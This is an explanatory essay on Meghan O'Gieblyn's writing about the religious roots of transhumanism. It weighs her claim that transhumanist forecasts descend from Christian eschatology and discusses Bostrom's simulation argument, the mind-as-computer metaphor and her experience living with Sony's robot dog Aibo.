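# Meghan O'Gieblyn on the religious roots of transhumanism and AI

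## Who is Meghan O'Gieblyn, and how did she come to write about AI?

Meghan O'Gieblyn is an American essayist and critic who writes about technology, philosophy and religion. Her best-known book, *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), is about religious ideas that reappear in discussions of artificial intelligence. It developed an interest she had already written about in "Ghost in the Cloud" (2017), a long essay about her move from evangelical Christianity to transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. O'Gieblyn held this view for a time after she stopped believing in God, but later concluded that it had restored much of her former faith in scientific terms.

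Meghan O'Gieblyn is a former theology student, and her training helps her write about AI partly because technologists make claims like those theologians argued over for centuries. Some predict that minds will outlive their bodies, or that the dead may return as software. Others defend machines whose reasoning nobody can follow on the ground that the machines know more than we do. Having studied the older arguments, she is well placed to recognize them when they recur. A reviewer for Shelf Awareness (2026) called her "the rare tech writer" willing to take on religion, humanity and AI together. A critic in The Point traces her habits as a reader to Bible college, where she spent hours on the parables of Jesus and in debates about predestination. She also once believed in both Christianity and transhumanism, which makes her hard to dismiss as a hostile outsider. Even the website of Ray Kurzweil,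 the futurist at the centre of her 2017 essay, reprinted a version of it.

### Bible school and the shape of history

O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family. She told Henry Carrigan (2026), in *Author Interview*, that she studied theology for two years at Moody Bible Institute in Chicago before a crisis of faith led her to leave. Two doctrines from those years are relevant to her later writing about machines.

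The first is dispensationalism, a Protestant teaching that divides history into successive eras, ending in Christ's return and a thousand-year kingdom. In each era, or dispensation, God reveals his truth in a new way. The most common version has seven, beginning with the innocence of Eden. O'Gieblyn's teachers placed the present in the sixth, the "Dispensation of Grace", just before the seventh and last, the "Millennial Kingdom". The doctrine belongs to eschatology, the part of theology that concerns the end of history, the resurrection of the dead and the final judgement. It also lets ordinary believers place themselves in history, since they know roughly how much of it has passed and how it will end.

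The second is strict Calvinism. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, a radio interview first broadcast in 2021, O'Gieblyn recalled learning that God settles each person's salvation before birth, and that people who had no choice in the matter would still suffer in hell for eternity. She thought this was unjust, but her professors replied that God's ways are higher than ours. She found the same reply in the Book of Job, where a man suffering terribly asks why and is told, in her paraphrase, that his mind is too small. Years later she recognised it again in defences of algorithms that even their designers cannot explain.

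Her doubts began in earnest in her second year, when she read *The Brothers Karamazov* and took up the problem of evil, the question of how a benevolent and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. Classmates assured her that every Christian struggled with this. But she planned to become a missionary, and she pictured herself breaking down in some remote country when a prospective convert pointed to contradictions she could not explain. She describes this in *God in the Machine*, the shorter version of the 2017 essay that ran in *The Guardian*.

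By her account, O'Gieblyn mourned the loss of God less than the loss of the story her faith had given her, "an arc bending towards a moment of final redemption". Without it, even the days seemed to have no direction. The page for a podcast she recorded that year, Redding and O'Gieblyn (2017), *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism*, describes losing faith more generally as losing a narrative of history. She had also believed that God made her body in his image and meant to carry her into eternity in it. Now she saw it as matter, subject to the same decay as any other matter. The usual secular advice did not help. Jean-Paul Sartre held that life has no meaning in advance and that each of us must give it one, but O'Gieblyn told WNYC that she had wanted a meaning that existed in the world, not a private one.

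### What Kurzweil predicted

O'Gieblyn says that in 2006 a bartender at the Chicago jazz club where she worked lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *All the Eternal Questions*, a review of her book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, dates the loan to around 2009. Her date is better because she ties it to her departure from Bible school a few years before. The later date may come from a 2009 documentary about Kurzweil that she describes at the start of "Ghost in the Cloud".

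Kurzweil is an American inventor who became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. Transhumanism began some years before his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, among people in the Californian technology industry who kept in touch through newsletters, mailing lists and conferences. O'Gieblyn told the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* that the idea probably reached the mainstream with the book (transcript published by The Nation, 2024).

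His scheme, as she summarises it in the *Guardian* text (the Oxford Martin School keeps a copy online), starts from a division of all evolution into epochs. Humanity has reached the fifth, in which human intelligence begins to merge with technology. Kurzweil counts six, so that his readers, like the students at Moody, live in the last era but one. Ahead lies the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Kurzweil dates it to 2045. (Both the six epochs and the date come from his later book, *The Singularity Is Near*, of 2005; O'Gieblyn's summary runs the two books together.)

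Kurzweil's evidence persuaded O'Gieblyn, even though her upbringing might have made her wary of his predictions. She had grown up among pastors who kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, the moment when Christ is to take believers up to heaven. Kurzweil cited Moore's law, the observation that the processing power of computers doubles about every two years. At that rate, processing power grows 32-fold in a decade and almost 33,000-fold in thirty years. Once you accept that progress is both inevitable and accelerating, she told Emily Wenger in *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, "essentially anything becomes possible".

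O'Gieblyn describes the arc of progress as curving into a vertical line at the Singularity, but steady doubling every two years never produces a vertical line. Kurzweil needs the further assumption that intelligent machines will design better machines, and that each improvement will shorten the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, then any number of doublings fits inside two years, and the curve does have a singularity in the mathematical sense. Physical limits would stop a real process well short of infinity, so the prediction amounts to a very fast rise, and it depends far more on the feedback between machines than on Moore's law. O'Gieblyn came to a milder version of this doubt. She told Wenger that the law sounds like a law of physics but that people have contested it, and she suspected that the story convinced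 her partly because she already knew it from elsewhere.

The predictions about human life follow from that rise. Bodies would become immune to disease and decay. People would load knowledge directly into their brains. Molecular-scale machines would turn the Earth into a paradise, and humanity would then spread to other planets. The most important prediction for O'Gieblyn was mind uploading, the proposal to copy a person's mental patterns onto a computer so that the person outlives the body.

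Uploading counts as survival only on a particular view of what a person is. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist". He thinks a person is a pattern of matter and energy that persists through time, whatever particular matter carries it. On this view the body is a kind of hardware, and the same pattern running on a supercomputer would be the same person. Kurzweil extends the idea to the dead. O'Gieblyn's essay "Ghost in the Cloud" opens with him in a storage unit, among boxes of his late father's photographs, letters and financial documents, from which he hopes to bring his father back. The publisher Fitzcarraldo Editions reproduces the scene on its blog. Even a convinced patternist might hesitate at the idea of reviving someone this way, because letters and bank statements are only traces of the pattern, which a scan of a living brain would at least record.

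Transhumanists deny that there is a soul, but O'Gieblyn says that the idea of a pattern that outlasts the body satisfies the same longing. Transhumanism also gave her back the belief that history has a direction and that the body has a future. And it removed the problem that had broken her faith, because if humans bring about their own redemption by trial and error, there is no all-powerful God to answer for the suffering along the way.

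Within months she was studying nanotechnology and brain–computer interfaces at the public library, and had found the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation built by our descendants. She came to suspect that transhumanist forecasts described the same events as biblical prophecy, and she searched the prophetic books for signs of a revolution in computing. She told WNYC, however, that she noticed the likeness between the two creeds only years later. The two accounts are consistent if her explanation of the likeness is what changed. In 2006 it seemed to show that the prophecies were true. Later she took it as a clue to the origins of the forecasts and to her own motives. In a passage of the 2021 book quoted by The Marginalian (2023), she calls her interest in Kurzweil "a kind of transference", which let her keep thinking about the theological problems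 of Bible school in other terms.

### The essays and books

O'Gieblyn began by writing about Christianity. She told Carrigan she did so largely to work out what that part of her life had meant. She extended that inquiry to technology in "Ghost in the Cloud," published in the magazine *n+1* in spring 2017, which argues that transhumanist theories of the future are an outgrowth of Christian eschatology. Her first essay collection, *Interior States*, followed in 2018 and won the Believer Book Award for nonfiction.

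After that, more of her work was about technology. According to O'Gieblyn's own list of her writings, she wrote a column called "Objects of Despair" for *The Paris Review* in 2019 and an advice column called "Cloud Support" for *Wired* from 2020 to 2024. (Some biographical notes, including the American Academy of Arts and Sciences', still describe the *Wired* column as current.) In 2021 *n+1* published "Babel", her essay on language models, which are AI systems that can write because they are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so she was writing about such systems before most of the public had used one.

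*God, Human, Animal, Machine* came out that August. Kirkus Reviews described its subject as the way technology has taken over the metaphors of religion, and the book was a finalist for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize in science and technology. *Harper's* published her essay "Exiled" and later, in its January 2022 issue, "Routine Maintenance", about habit in an automated world. *The Baffler* has published "Sentience and Sensibility". In 2023 the American Academy of Arts and Letters gave her its Benjamin H. Danks Award, according to her publisher, Penguin Random House.

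O'Gieblyn returned to AI in two 2026 essays. "We Did Our Best!", in the June 25 issue of The New York Review of Books, begins with a friend's suggestion that the field exists because men envy women's power to create life. O'Gieblyn was not convinced, because while researching her book she had found that the women in AI seemed, if anything, more prone than the men to speak of their machines as children. "Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise", in The Yale Review, reconsiders "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), in which the feminist theorist Donna Haraway took the cyborg, part human and part machine, as an emblem of political freedom. O'Gieblyn finds that hope hard to sustain now that models are proprietary and opaque. Though the subject is secular, she still uses the vocabulary of Moody, writing of "the long-awaited dispensation of the cyborg" and calling the techniques companies use to try to read their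 own models "gnostic", after the early Christian sects that sought salvation in secret knowledge.

Her memoir *Will and Attention* (2026) is mostly about other subjects, including how a divided self can change at all. Its title comes from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who held that people should try to cure their faults by attention and not by will. But one of its themes bears on the earlier essays: O'Gieblyn told David Y. (2026), in *In the Sickness Lies the Cure*, that she had grown sceptical of the authority memoirists claim by speaking from a new life in which all their past follies are plain. She told Carrigan that the story of losing one's faith has the plot of a conversion story in reverse. "Ghost in the Cloud" is such a story, written about a decade after the events. It is good evidence of how transhumanism can appeal to a former believer, but weaker evidence of what most transhumanists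 want from it.

Besides her personal reasons for writing about AI, O'Gieblyn was dissatisfied with criticism of technology. She told Publishers Weekly in 2021 that she wrote *God, Human, Animal, Machine* because such criticism tended to look only at immediate economic or political effects. She saw in it "almost a historical amnesia", with people arguing about AI without connecting their arguments to much older ones about how the mind relates to the body, or whether we have free will. This is a more modest charge than the one in "Ghost in the Cloud", that transhumanists inherited their questions from Christianity. Showing that takes a different kind of evidence, because two groups can arrive at the same question independently.

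## Does transhumanism descend from Christian beliefs about the end of the world?

In "Ghost in the Cloud", O'Gieblyn writes that although few transhumanists would admit it, their theories about the future are "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology". She also claims that transhumanism resembles Christianity and that it meets the same need, the wish not to die and to have history lead somewhere. Both of these claims are easier to support than the claim that transhumanism descends from Christianity.

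The resemblance is sometimes close, and more specific than a general wish for long life. Kurzweil expects people who live until 2045 to escape death, which O'Gieblyn compares to the Apostle Paul's line, "We will not all sleep, but we shall all be changed." In both accounts, the last generation skips death and the dead return to join it.

Descent would explain the resemblance, but so might a shared wish to escape death. If people everywhere have that wish, some of them will invent similar stories without borrowing from one another. O'Gieblyn herself said, on a podcast transcribed by The Nation, that the habit of separating mind from body appears in children and in cultures all over the world. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose simulation argument had gripped her, traces the wish to escape death to before Christianity. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with an epic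 from about 1700 BC, in which the Sumerian king Gilgamesh finds a herb of immortality on the sea bed and loses it to a snake. So to show descent, O'Gieblyn needs evidence that particular people passed these ideas on.

### The chain from Roger Bacon to Kurzweil

Most Christians have believed that God will raise the dead by supernatural means. O'Gieblyn argues that since the Middle Ages a minority have thought that humans could do it through science, and that transhumanism comes from this minority.

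In the Oxford Martin School's copy of the *Guardian* text, O'Gieblyn begins the history with Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar who tried to make an elixir that would give the body the qualities Paul ascribes to the resurrected. Dante, in the *Paradiso*, invented the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, to describe his ascent into heaven. Henry Francis Cary's 1814 translation rendered this as "that transhuman change". In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, read Darwin and concluded that humans could direct their own evolution until they could raise the dead through "knowledge and common labour", without a miracle. In 1949 the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge. This would lead to what he called the Omega Point, where humanity would break out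 of space and time and unite with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a British biologist, removed God from the idea and named it transhumanism. The Extropians, a group of Californian technologists, formed the modern movement in the late 1980s, and Kurzweil made it popular.

Some of these links are weak. O'Gieblyn reads Dante's lines as a dramatisation of the resurrection, but she describes the resurrection as happening to all the dead at once, at the end of history. Dante is one living man, and he compares himself to a pagan, the fisherman Glaucus, who in Ovid eats a herb and becomes a sea god. Bacon's elixir shows that a Christian could think of medicine in terms of the resurrection. But Taoists in China also sought physical immortality, as Bostrom notes, so the search does not need a Christian source. The *Guardian* text's only evidence of a link between Fedorov and Teilhard is that their ideas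 are alike, and two Christians could each have reached those ideas by reading Darwin alongside the Bible.

The link between Teilhard and Huxley is the easiest for historians to check, because both men left letters and notes. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found that much of the influence ran from Huxley to Teilhard. Teilhard had read Huxley's books before they met, and in 1941 he told a friend that Huxley's essays came very close to his own thinking, except that God was missing. He took from Huxley the idea that humans are evolution become conscious of itself, and always credited him for it. Huxley had been writing about progress in evolution since the 1920s, and his views hardly changed after he got to know Teilhard in 1946. He did borrow some of the priest's vocabulary, which Dunér allows may have included "transhuman".

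Huxley gave a different source for the word. In a private note of February 1951, he recalled that a character in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* uses "transhuman", and asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the new word in a lecture in Washington that April and brought it to a wide audience in a book of essays in 1957. These dates explain why O'Gieblyn gives 1951 in print and 1957, hesitantly, on the podcast. Her printed date is correct for the first public use. Other writers give 1927. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (Dard and Moatti, 2016) traces that mistake to a 1927 book by Huxley in which the word appears only in the revised edition of 1957.

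Huxley was not the first to use the word "transhumanism" either. Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak, in *The History of Transhumanism* (2015), found that the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall used it in 1940 to write about Saint Paul. Dard and Moatti found a secular use in a 1939 lecture by the French engineer Jean Coutrot. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous, but nobody has shown that either man got the word from the other.

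The note about Eliot weakens the line of descent O'Gieblyn traces but helps her broader case. Eliot was a Christian, and in the play the word describes a path through suffering to spiritual illumination. Huxley thought every society needed a religion and was trying to design one that fitted evolutionary biology. So at least one founder of transhumanism built it to replace Christianity, though that doesn't necessarily mean it descended from Christianity.

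The link between Huxley and the modern transhumanist movement is weak. Dunér reports that Natasha Vita-More, a pioneer of the movement, calls the supposed connection a "misconception", and that the historian Elise Bohan calls it an "error". In April 1998, about a decade after the Extropians began, Quinn (1998), in *The first transhumanist*, asked the other members of their mailing list whether anyone knew Huxley's writing. That is only one message, but it would be surprising if the movement had learned its ideas from him. Transhumanists may also have a motive for disowning Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Dunér hypothesizes that Huxley shaped a way of thinking that later transhumanists took up, whether or not they had read him.

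O'Gieblyn also calls the Omega Point an "obvious precursor" of the Singularity. Bostrom traces the Singularity to other sources. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann, a founder of computing, had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the feedback on which Kurzweil's forecast depends, in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Good's argument doesn't depend on Teilhard, and its outcome differs from Teilhard's, in which human minds merge with God. Bostrom adds that Teilhard's version has not caught on among transhumanists. He is writing the history of his own movement, but Good's reasoning does not rely on theology.

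### Kurzweil's river and Origen's

O'Gieblyn's most striking example of resemblance concerns what makes a resurrected person the same person. On the podcast, she recalled that Kurzweil compares a mind to the ripples in a river, where the water molecules keep changing but the pattern stays the same. Origen of Alexandria, a third-century theologian, had used the same image.

Origen recognised that the matter in a body changes throughout life and after death passes into plants, animals and then other people, so God could not return every particle to a single rightful owner. He compared the body to a river, whose matter keeps changing while its form remains. For a person, that form is the appearance by which we recognise Peter or Paul, and Origen believed that God will give it new matter, suited to heaven, at the resurrection. Kurzweil reasons the same way in his patternism, arguing that the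 person must be the pattern because the particles in a brain are constantly replaced.

O'Gieblyn's paraphrase has Origen saying that the soul is a pattern, but in the passages that survive he is talking about the form of the body. This matters because Origen believed in a soul as well, and each form belonged to one soul. Kurzweil has only the pattern, and patterns can be copied. If a computer ran two copies of you, each would have an equal claim to be you, although they would plainly be two people. Origen did not have to face this difficulty, and patternists do. (Whether a copy would have any experience at all is a further question.)

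The disputes around the two theories also match. Some early Christians, including the Gnostic sects, held that only the soul would survive. Tertullian, a church father of the generation before Origen, insisted that the same flesh must rise. O'Gieblyn told Wenger that such writers wondered whether God would have to restore all the hair and fingernails a person had ever lost. Transhumanists who think survival has to be bodily tend to favour cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Others favour uploading, and some of them deny that it abandons the body. The philosopher Eric Steinhart writes that uploading aims at "the intensification of the flesh".

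O'Gieblyn complains that transhumanists argue about all this as though nobody had done so before. Steinhart is a poor example, since in 2008 he published an article called "Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism", which Dard and Moatti cite. But she may be right about most of them. She said on the podcast that transhumanists obviously do not read the church fathers, and asked how the same metaphors keep recurring. If they have not read the fathers, they did not take the river image directly from Origen. They might have absorbed it indirectly, but the image is older than Christianity. Heraclitus had used a river to think about change some seven centuries before Origen, who had a Greek education. It is more likely that the metaphors recur because Christians and transhumanists face the same problem. Anyone who believes that a person can survive the loss of their body has to say what survives,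 and there are only a few candidates: the matter, the form or a soul. Two groups that worked through these options separately would end up with much the same factions.

### Programmers in place of God

O'Gieblyn finds another old doctrine, creation, in Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003). She summarises him as arguing that we "likely" live in a simulation built by our posthuman descendants. In fact he argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

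- almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to be able to simulate their ancestors in detail;
- almost none of those that do survive choose to run many such simulations;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that gain the ability to simulate histories, *q* the fraction of those that use it, and *n* the average number of histories that each of these simulates. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is *pqn* / (*pqn* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand gains the ability and only one in a thousand of those uses it, but each user runs a billion simulations. Then *pqn* is 1,000, and about 99.9% of people are simulated. The fraction is small only if *p* or *q* is small enough to offset an enormous *n*, and these two possibilities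 are the first two propositions. Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions rather than accepting the third. He also assumes that a computer could have conscious experiences, and anyone who rejects this can reject the argument.

O'Gieblyn calls Bostrom's simulation theory "an argument for intelligent design", although it avoids anything supernatural. The makers it proposes would stand outside our world and might bring us back after death, and Bostrom concedes that they would be "like gods" to us. But a traditional argument from design infers a maker from something that looks made, such as an eye, while Bostrom reasons from the relative numbers of simulated and unsimulated minds.

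Her description better fits what Bostrom's admirers did with the simulation idea. Online she found an "Argument for Virtuous Engineers", which held that our makers must be good, because only a harmonious society could last long enough to build such technology, and only virtuous beings could live in harmony. She soon did similar theology herself. Peterson (2017), in *Transhumanism*, quotes a passage in which she revisits Pascal, Leibniz and Augustine, replacing "God" with "programmers". This made the problem of evil easier, because suffering no longer needed the reason that a perfect God would have to have for it, and might just be the result of a bug in the code. She later objected that the theory doesn't explain where the world came from, because the programmers need an origin too. This is a good objection to simulation as a creation story, but Bostrom had not offered it as one.

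### Is progress a Christian idea?

The best evidence that transhumanism descends from Christianity would be a shared feature that transhumanism does not need, since it could have developed a necessary feature independently. The strongest candidate is the view of history as a line moving forward through time. O'Gieblyn told Wenger that this modern idea of progress owes much to the Christian expectation of the end of the world. She pointed out that the ancient Greeks tended to think civilisations rise and fall in cycles, so a belief in progress does not seem to be innate.

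Transhumanists would reply that their idea of progress comes from the Enlightenment. Max More, who gave the movement's name its modern technological sense according to Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*, even proposed a new calendar. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, it would start from the publication of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, the 1620 book that called for a science based on experiment. O'Gieblyn's history starts instead with Roger Bacon. Bostrom makes the case for Enlightenment roots in more detail, citing two men whose hopes for longer life did not depend on a last judgement or a final transformation of the world. Benjamin Franklin wished that he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived a century later to see how America had turned out. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested that medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit,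 though he did not think people would become immortal.

But some of Bostrom's evidence also fits a religious origin. He uses Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) to mark the Renaissance, and in that text God tells man to be the "free and proud shaper" of his own being. O'Gieblyn also names Pico as an influence on transhumanism, because he believed humans could climb higher than the angels. Both sides can claim him because most Renaissance humanists were Christians.

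In *Meaning in History* (1949), the philosopher Karl Löwith had made the general argument that modern believers in progress, from Condorcet to Marx, moved the Christian hope of a final fulfilment into this world. On that view, the Enlightenment roots that Bostrom prefers are themselves Christian, and O'Gieblyn's argument doesn't need Teilhard or Huxley.

Hans Blumenberg answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that the Christian end of the world breaks into history from outside, while progress extends into the future something that is already happening. He traced the idea of progress partly to astronomy, where records that took longer than a lifetime to collect showed that knowledge could grow from one generation to the next, and partly to early modern writers, who came to believe that they could surpass the ancients. But he thought Christianity had taught Europeans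 to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole is for. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, the question remained, and they stretched the modest idea of progress until it seemed to provide a new one, a process he called "reoccupation".

Kurzweil fits Blumenberg's account better than Löwith's. Moore's law describes a modest kind of progress, a trend that engineers observed and extended. Kurzweil goes far beyond what that trend can support when he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, ending with the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. In doing so, he answers a question about history as a whole that Christians used to answer. If this reading is correct, O'Gieblyn is right that transhumanists inherited something from Christianity, but what they inherited was a question, and it doesn't follow that their answer is the Christian one with God removed.

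### Does the origin matter?

Critics have long mocked the Singularity as "the rapture of the nerds". Kurzweil replied to this kind of charge in *The Singularity Is Near*, granting that his forecasts have apparent similarities to religious ones but saying that he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He said he began studying technology trends as an inventor, so that his products would be ready when the market and the components were. His plan to bring back his father suggests that he had other motives as well, but hoping that a trend will continue doesn't make it less real.

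He also wrote to O'Gieblyn after her essay appeared. She recalled on the podcast that he said he liked the piece, and that anyone who talks about the transcendent has to use metaphors, which are premodern for religious people and technological for him. She took him to imply that they were all describing the same thing. He accepted the resemblance but treated religion as an early and confused forecast of technology. She had believed something close to this herself when she searched the prophets for signs of a revolution in computing, and she found his reply "a little bit eerie".

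The resemblance is not enough reason to dismiss the Singularity, though other writers think it is. The Kenyon Review (2013) compared the Singularity with several religions' ideas of immortality and concluded that "religious silliness is hard to kill". Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers eventually accepted it because they found the radiation it predicted. The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that transhumanists can name the Enlightenment as their source without accepting everything in it. They could also name Christianity as a source without accepting all of its beliefs.

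The origins of a belief matter in deciding how far to trust someone's confidence in it. If people would expect to live forever regardless of the evidence, their expectation is no evidence that they will. O'Gieblyn's own history is an example, since she came to suspect that she had found Moore's law persuasive because the story was familiar. This is a reason to re-examine the forecasts without relying on the forecasters' enthusiasm, but it does not show that the forecasts are false, and O'Gieblyn does not claim that it does.

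### Christians who welcome the comparison

Some Christians welcome the parallel. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who chaired the board of the Christian Transhumanist Association, told O'Gieblyn that technology "has a role in the process of redemption". He argued that the disciples had expected the Kingdom of God on earth, not in heaven, so human work might help bring it about. This is a serious reading of the New Testament, but his appeal to physics is much weaker. He suggested that quantum theory had confirmed that matter can have two natures, as Christ was both human and divine. A photon can behave like a wave in one experiment and a particle in another, but it is physical in both, so its behavior is not evidence about whether a man can be God.

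Christian transhumanists proudly tell much the same history as O'Gieblyn. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *WD Lighthall*, a page in its online notes, connects Lighthall's use of the word to Dante and the New Testament. O'Gieblyn said on the podcast that she learned of the Dante passage from Christian transhumanists. Her history of the word therefore began with people who wanted it to have a Christian origin, while Bostrom, who has written his own history, prefers a secular one.

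Micah Redding, who hosts the association's podcast, also used her story to support his cause. Redding (2017), in *N+1 Magazine*, described her as realising that she was on "a strange, winding path back to Christianity". In her essay, however, she had hoped that Benek would give her a way back to the faith, but she came away from him aware mainly of her own desperation. In the closing scene, which Peterson quotes at length, she watches joggers at dusk and sees in them the same ancient hope. She thinks it may be a delusion, but she is not sure that it would be more virtuous to accept that we are dust.

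Peterson, writing for the Christian website Mockingbird, admires the essay but rejects the theology that Benek and Redding draw from the parallel. He argues that transhumanists think people can save themselves by their own efforts, but that the redemption Jesus offers is not something anyone can achieve.

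## What does she think machines can tell us about minds?

Kurzweil could imagine running a person on a supercomputer because many scientists and philosophers already thought of the mind as a kind of computer. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, O'Gieblyn argues that this idea began as a metaphor that people slowly came to take literally. She thinks this is a problem because a computer can calculate and remember without feeling anything, so people who take the comparison literally leave felt experience out of their account of the mind.

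### How a metaphor became a theory

Metaphors of this kind are easy to overlook. In The Millions' interview *Through the Human Lens* (2021), O'Gieblyn gives the example of the future, which English speakers place "ahead" of them without noticing that they are comparing time to space. She thinks people stopped noticing the metaphors they used for computers too. AI researchers used to put words like "understand" in quotation marks when they wrote about machines, and at some point they stopped, though nobody had decided that the words were now literally true. She compares this to believers taking literally a passage of scripture that earlier generations read as a figure of speech. In a line that Ed Simon quotes in Chicago Review of Books' *Blurred Lines in "God, Human, Animal, Machine"*, she notes that people compared themselves to mills, clocks and telegraphs before they compared themselves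 to computers.

Some of the founders meant the comparison between minds and computers literally from the start. When Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, he modelled it on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed, as a theory of the brain, that networks of neurons carry out logical operations. Two years later John von Neumann used their simplified neurons to describe the design of an early electronic computer. But Turing's clerk also supports O'Gieblyn's main point, because Turing kept only the steps of the calculation and left out anything the clerk might feel, such as boredom.

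In *I Bark, Therefore I Am*, an extract from the book, O'Gieblyn traces the omission to René Descartes. In the seventeenth century he separated the mind, which each of us knows from the inside, from matter, which anyone can measure. She credits him for this, because physics could advance once scientists no longer had to mention God or themselves when describing nature. But they had set experience aside because it was hard to study, and she thinks some of their successors concluded that it does not exist.

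The scientists left out what philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with any felt experience. A neuroscientist could explain how the eye and brain distinguish red from green, and how that leads a driver to stop at a traffic light, without explaining why red looks like anything to the driver.

O'Gieblyn names Daniel Dennett as the main philosopher who denies that there is anything here to explain. She thinks the computer metaphor encouraged this view by suggesting that if computers can behave convincingly with no inner life, perhaps we can too. Her description is a little unfair to Dennett, who said repeatedly that consciousness exists but is not what people take it to be. He also argued that people are often wrong about their own experience, which is a better argument than science's failure to measure consciousness. For example, most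 of us believe we see a whole room in sharp detail, when only a small area at the centre of our vision is sharp. Galen Strawson, who calls Dennett's theory "the Great Denial", makes the strong reply that if you seem to be in pain, you are in pain. O'Gieblyn leans towards Strawson but hesitates, because if Dennett is right about how little we know of our own minds, she cannot tell whether she finds his theory illogical or only unflattering.

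She also thinks the metaphor tends to bring back the idea of a soul, which it was meant to replace. In The Paris Review's *Does Technology Have a Soul?* (2021), another extract, she points out that calling the mind software and the brain hardware makes the mind sound separate from the body, which is partly why mind uploading seems possible. The philosopher David Papineau notices a similar habit among neuroscientists who say that the brain "generates" consciousness, as if consciousness were a separate product. But a running program is a physical process. We can describe it without mentioning the chips, just as we can describe a chess game without mentioning the wood, and neither description implies a second kind of substance.

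O'Gieblyn also considers panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. Physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and many of the theory's defenders fill that gap with experience. In passages quoted by The Marginalian, she is less interested in whether trees are conscious than in what the theory implies about knowledge, since there is no clear line between a subjective mind and an objective world if reality itself is mental. She does not adopt panpsychism, and she suspects that people like it partly because they want to feel at home in the world again. Kurzweil had already shown her how persuasive a theory can be when it offers what one has lost. A well-known difficulty with panpsychism is that nobody has explained how countless tiny experiences would combine into one person's.

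### Living with a robot dog

The book opens with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which O'Gieblyn borrowed for some weeks. She taught it to roll over, shake and dance. Her husband called it "creepy" when he first saw it, but within days he was using its name and leaning down to pet it when it whimpered. When it peered into the gap beside the refrigerator, he said his old dog used to do that too. He turned against it again after it went round the apartment scanning the furniture and bookshelves, and the contract confirmed that its data went to the cloud. O'Gieblyn defended it, then put it back in its box. She had begun to notice its faint buzz when it moved, and to worry that her attachment was unnatural.

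This is good evidence about people. O'Gieblyn's husband knew that Aibo was a machine and disliked it, but still treated it as a dog. The reporter behind The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Aibo the robot dog will melt your heart with mechanical precision* (2018) gave one belly rubs and scolded it for being bad. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes a Buddhist priest in Japan conducting a memorial service for 109 robot pets in 2018, in front of about fifty people. But a funeral does not prove that the mourners thought the robots were alive. O'Gieblyn mentions that Japanese seamstresses have long held funerals for their worn-out needles, and presumably few of them thought the needles suffered.

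The episode isn't evidence about whether Aibo felt anything. Sony designed it to set off the reactions people have to dogs, so its owners would react the same way whether or not it had feelings. But that isn't a reason to always distrust those reactions. O'Gieblyn recalls that an editor changed "he" and "she" to "it" in Jane Goodall's work on chimpanzees, and that Goodall said her childhood dog had taught her that this was wrong. The same intuition was right about chimpanzees and presumably wrong about Aibo. We can distinguish the two cases by other evidence, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours and share a recent ancestor with us.

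O'Gieblyn even asks whether, if she can attribute life to the plastic dog Aibo, she might be making the same mistake when she attributes an inner life to herself. But she guessed at Aibo's feelings from its behaviour, whereas she knows she is in pain without watching herself wince.

She also accuses people of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that chess required a distinctly human intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, he said he realised that chess didn't require thought. For centuries people denied that animals had minds because animals could not reason, and now that machines can reason, people say feeling is what counts, which we share with animals. The charge is fair against anyone who changes the test just to keep humans superior. But Hofstadter may simply have learned that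 a fast enough search can replace whatever human chess players do. Chess was also never a good test of whether a machine has experiences.

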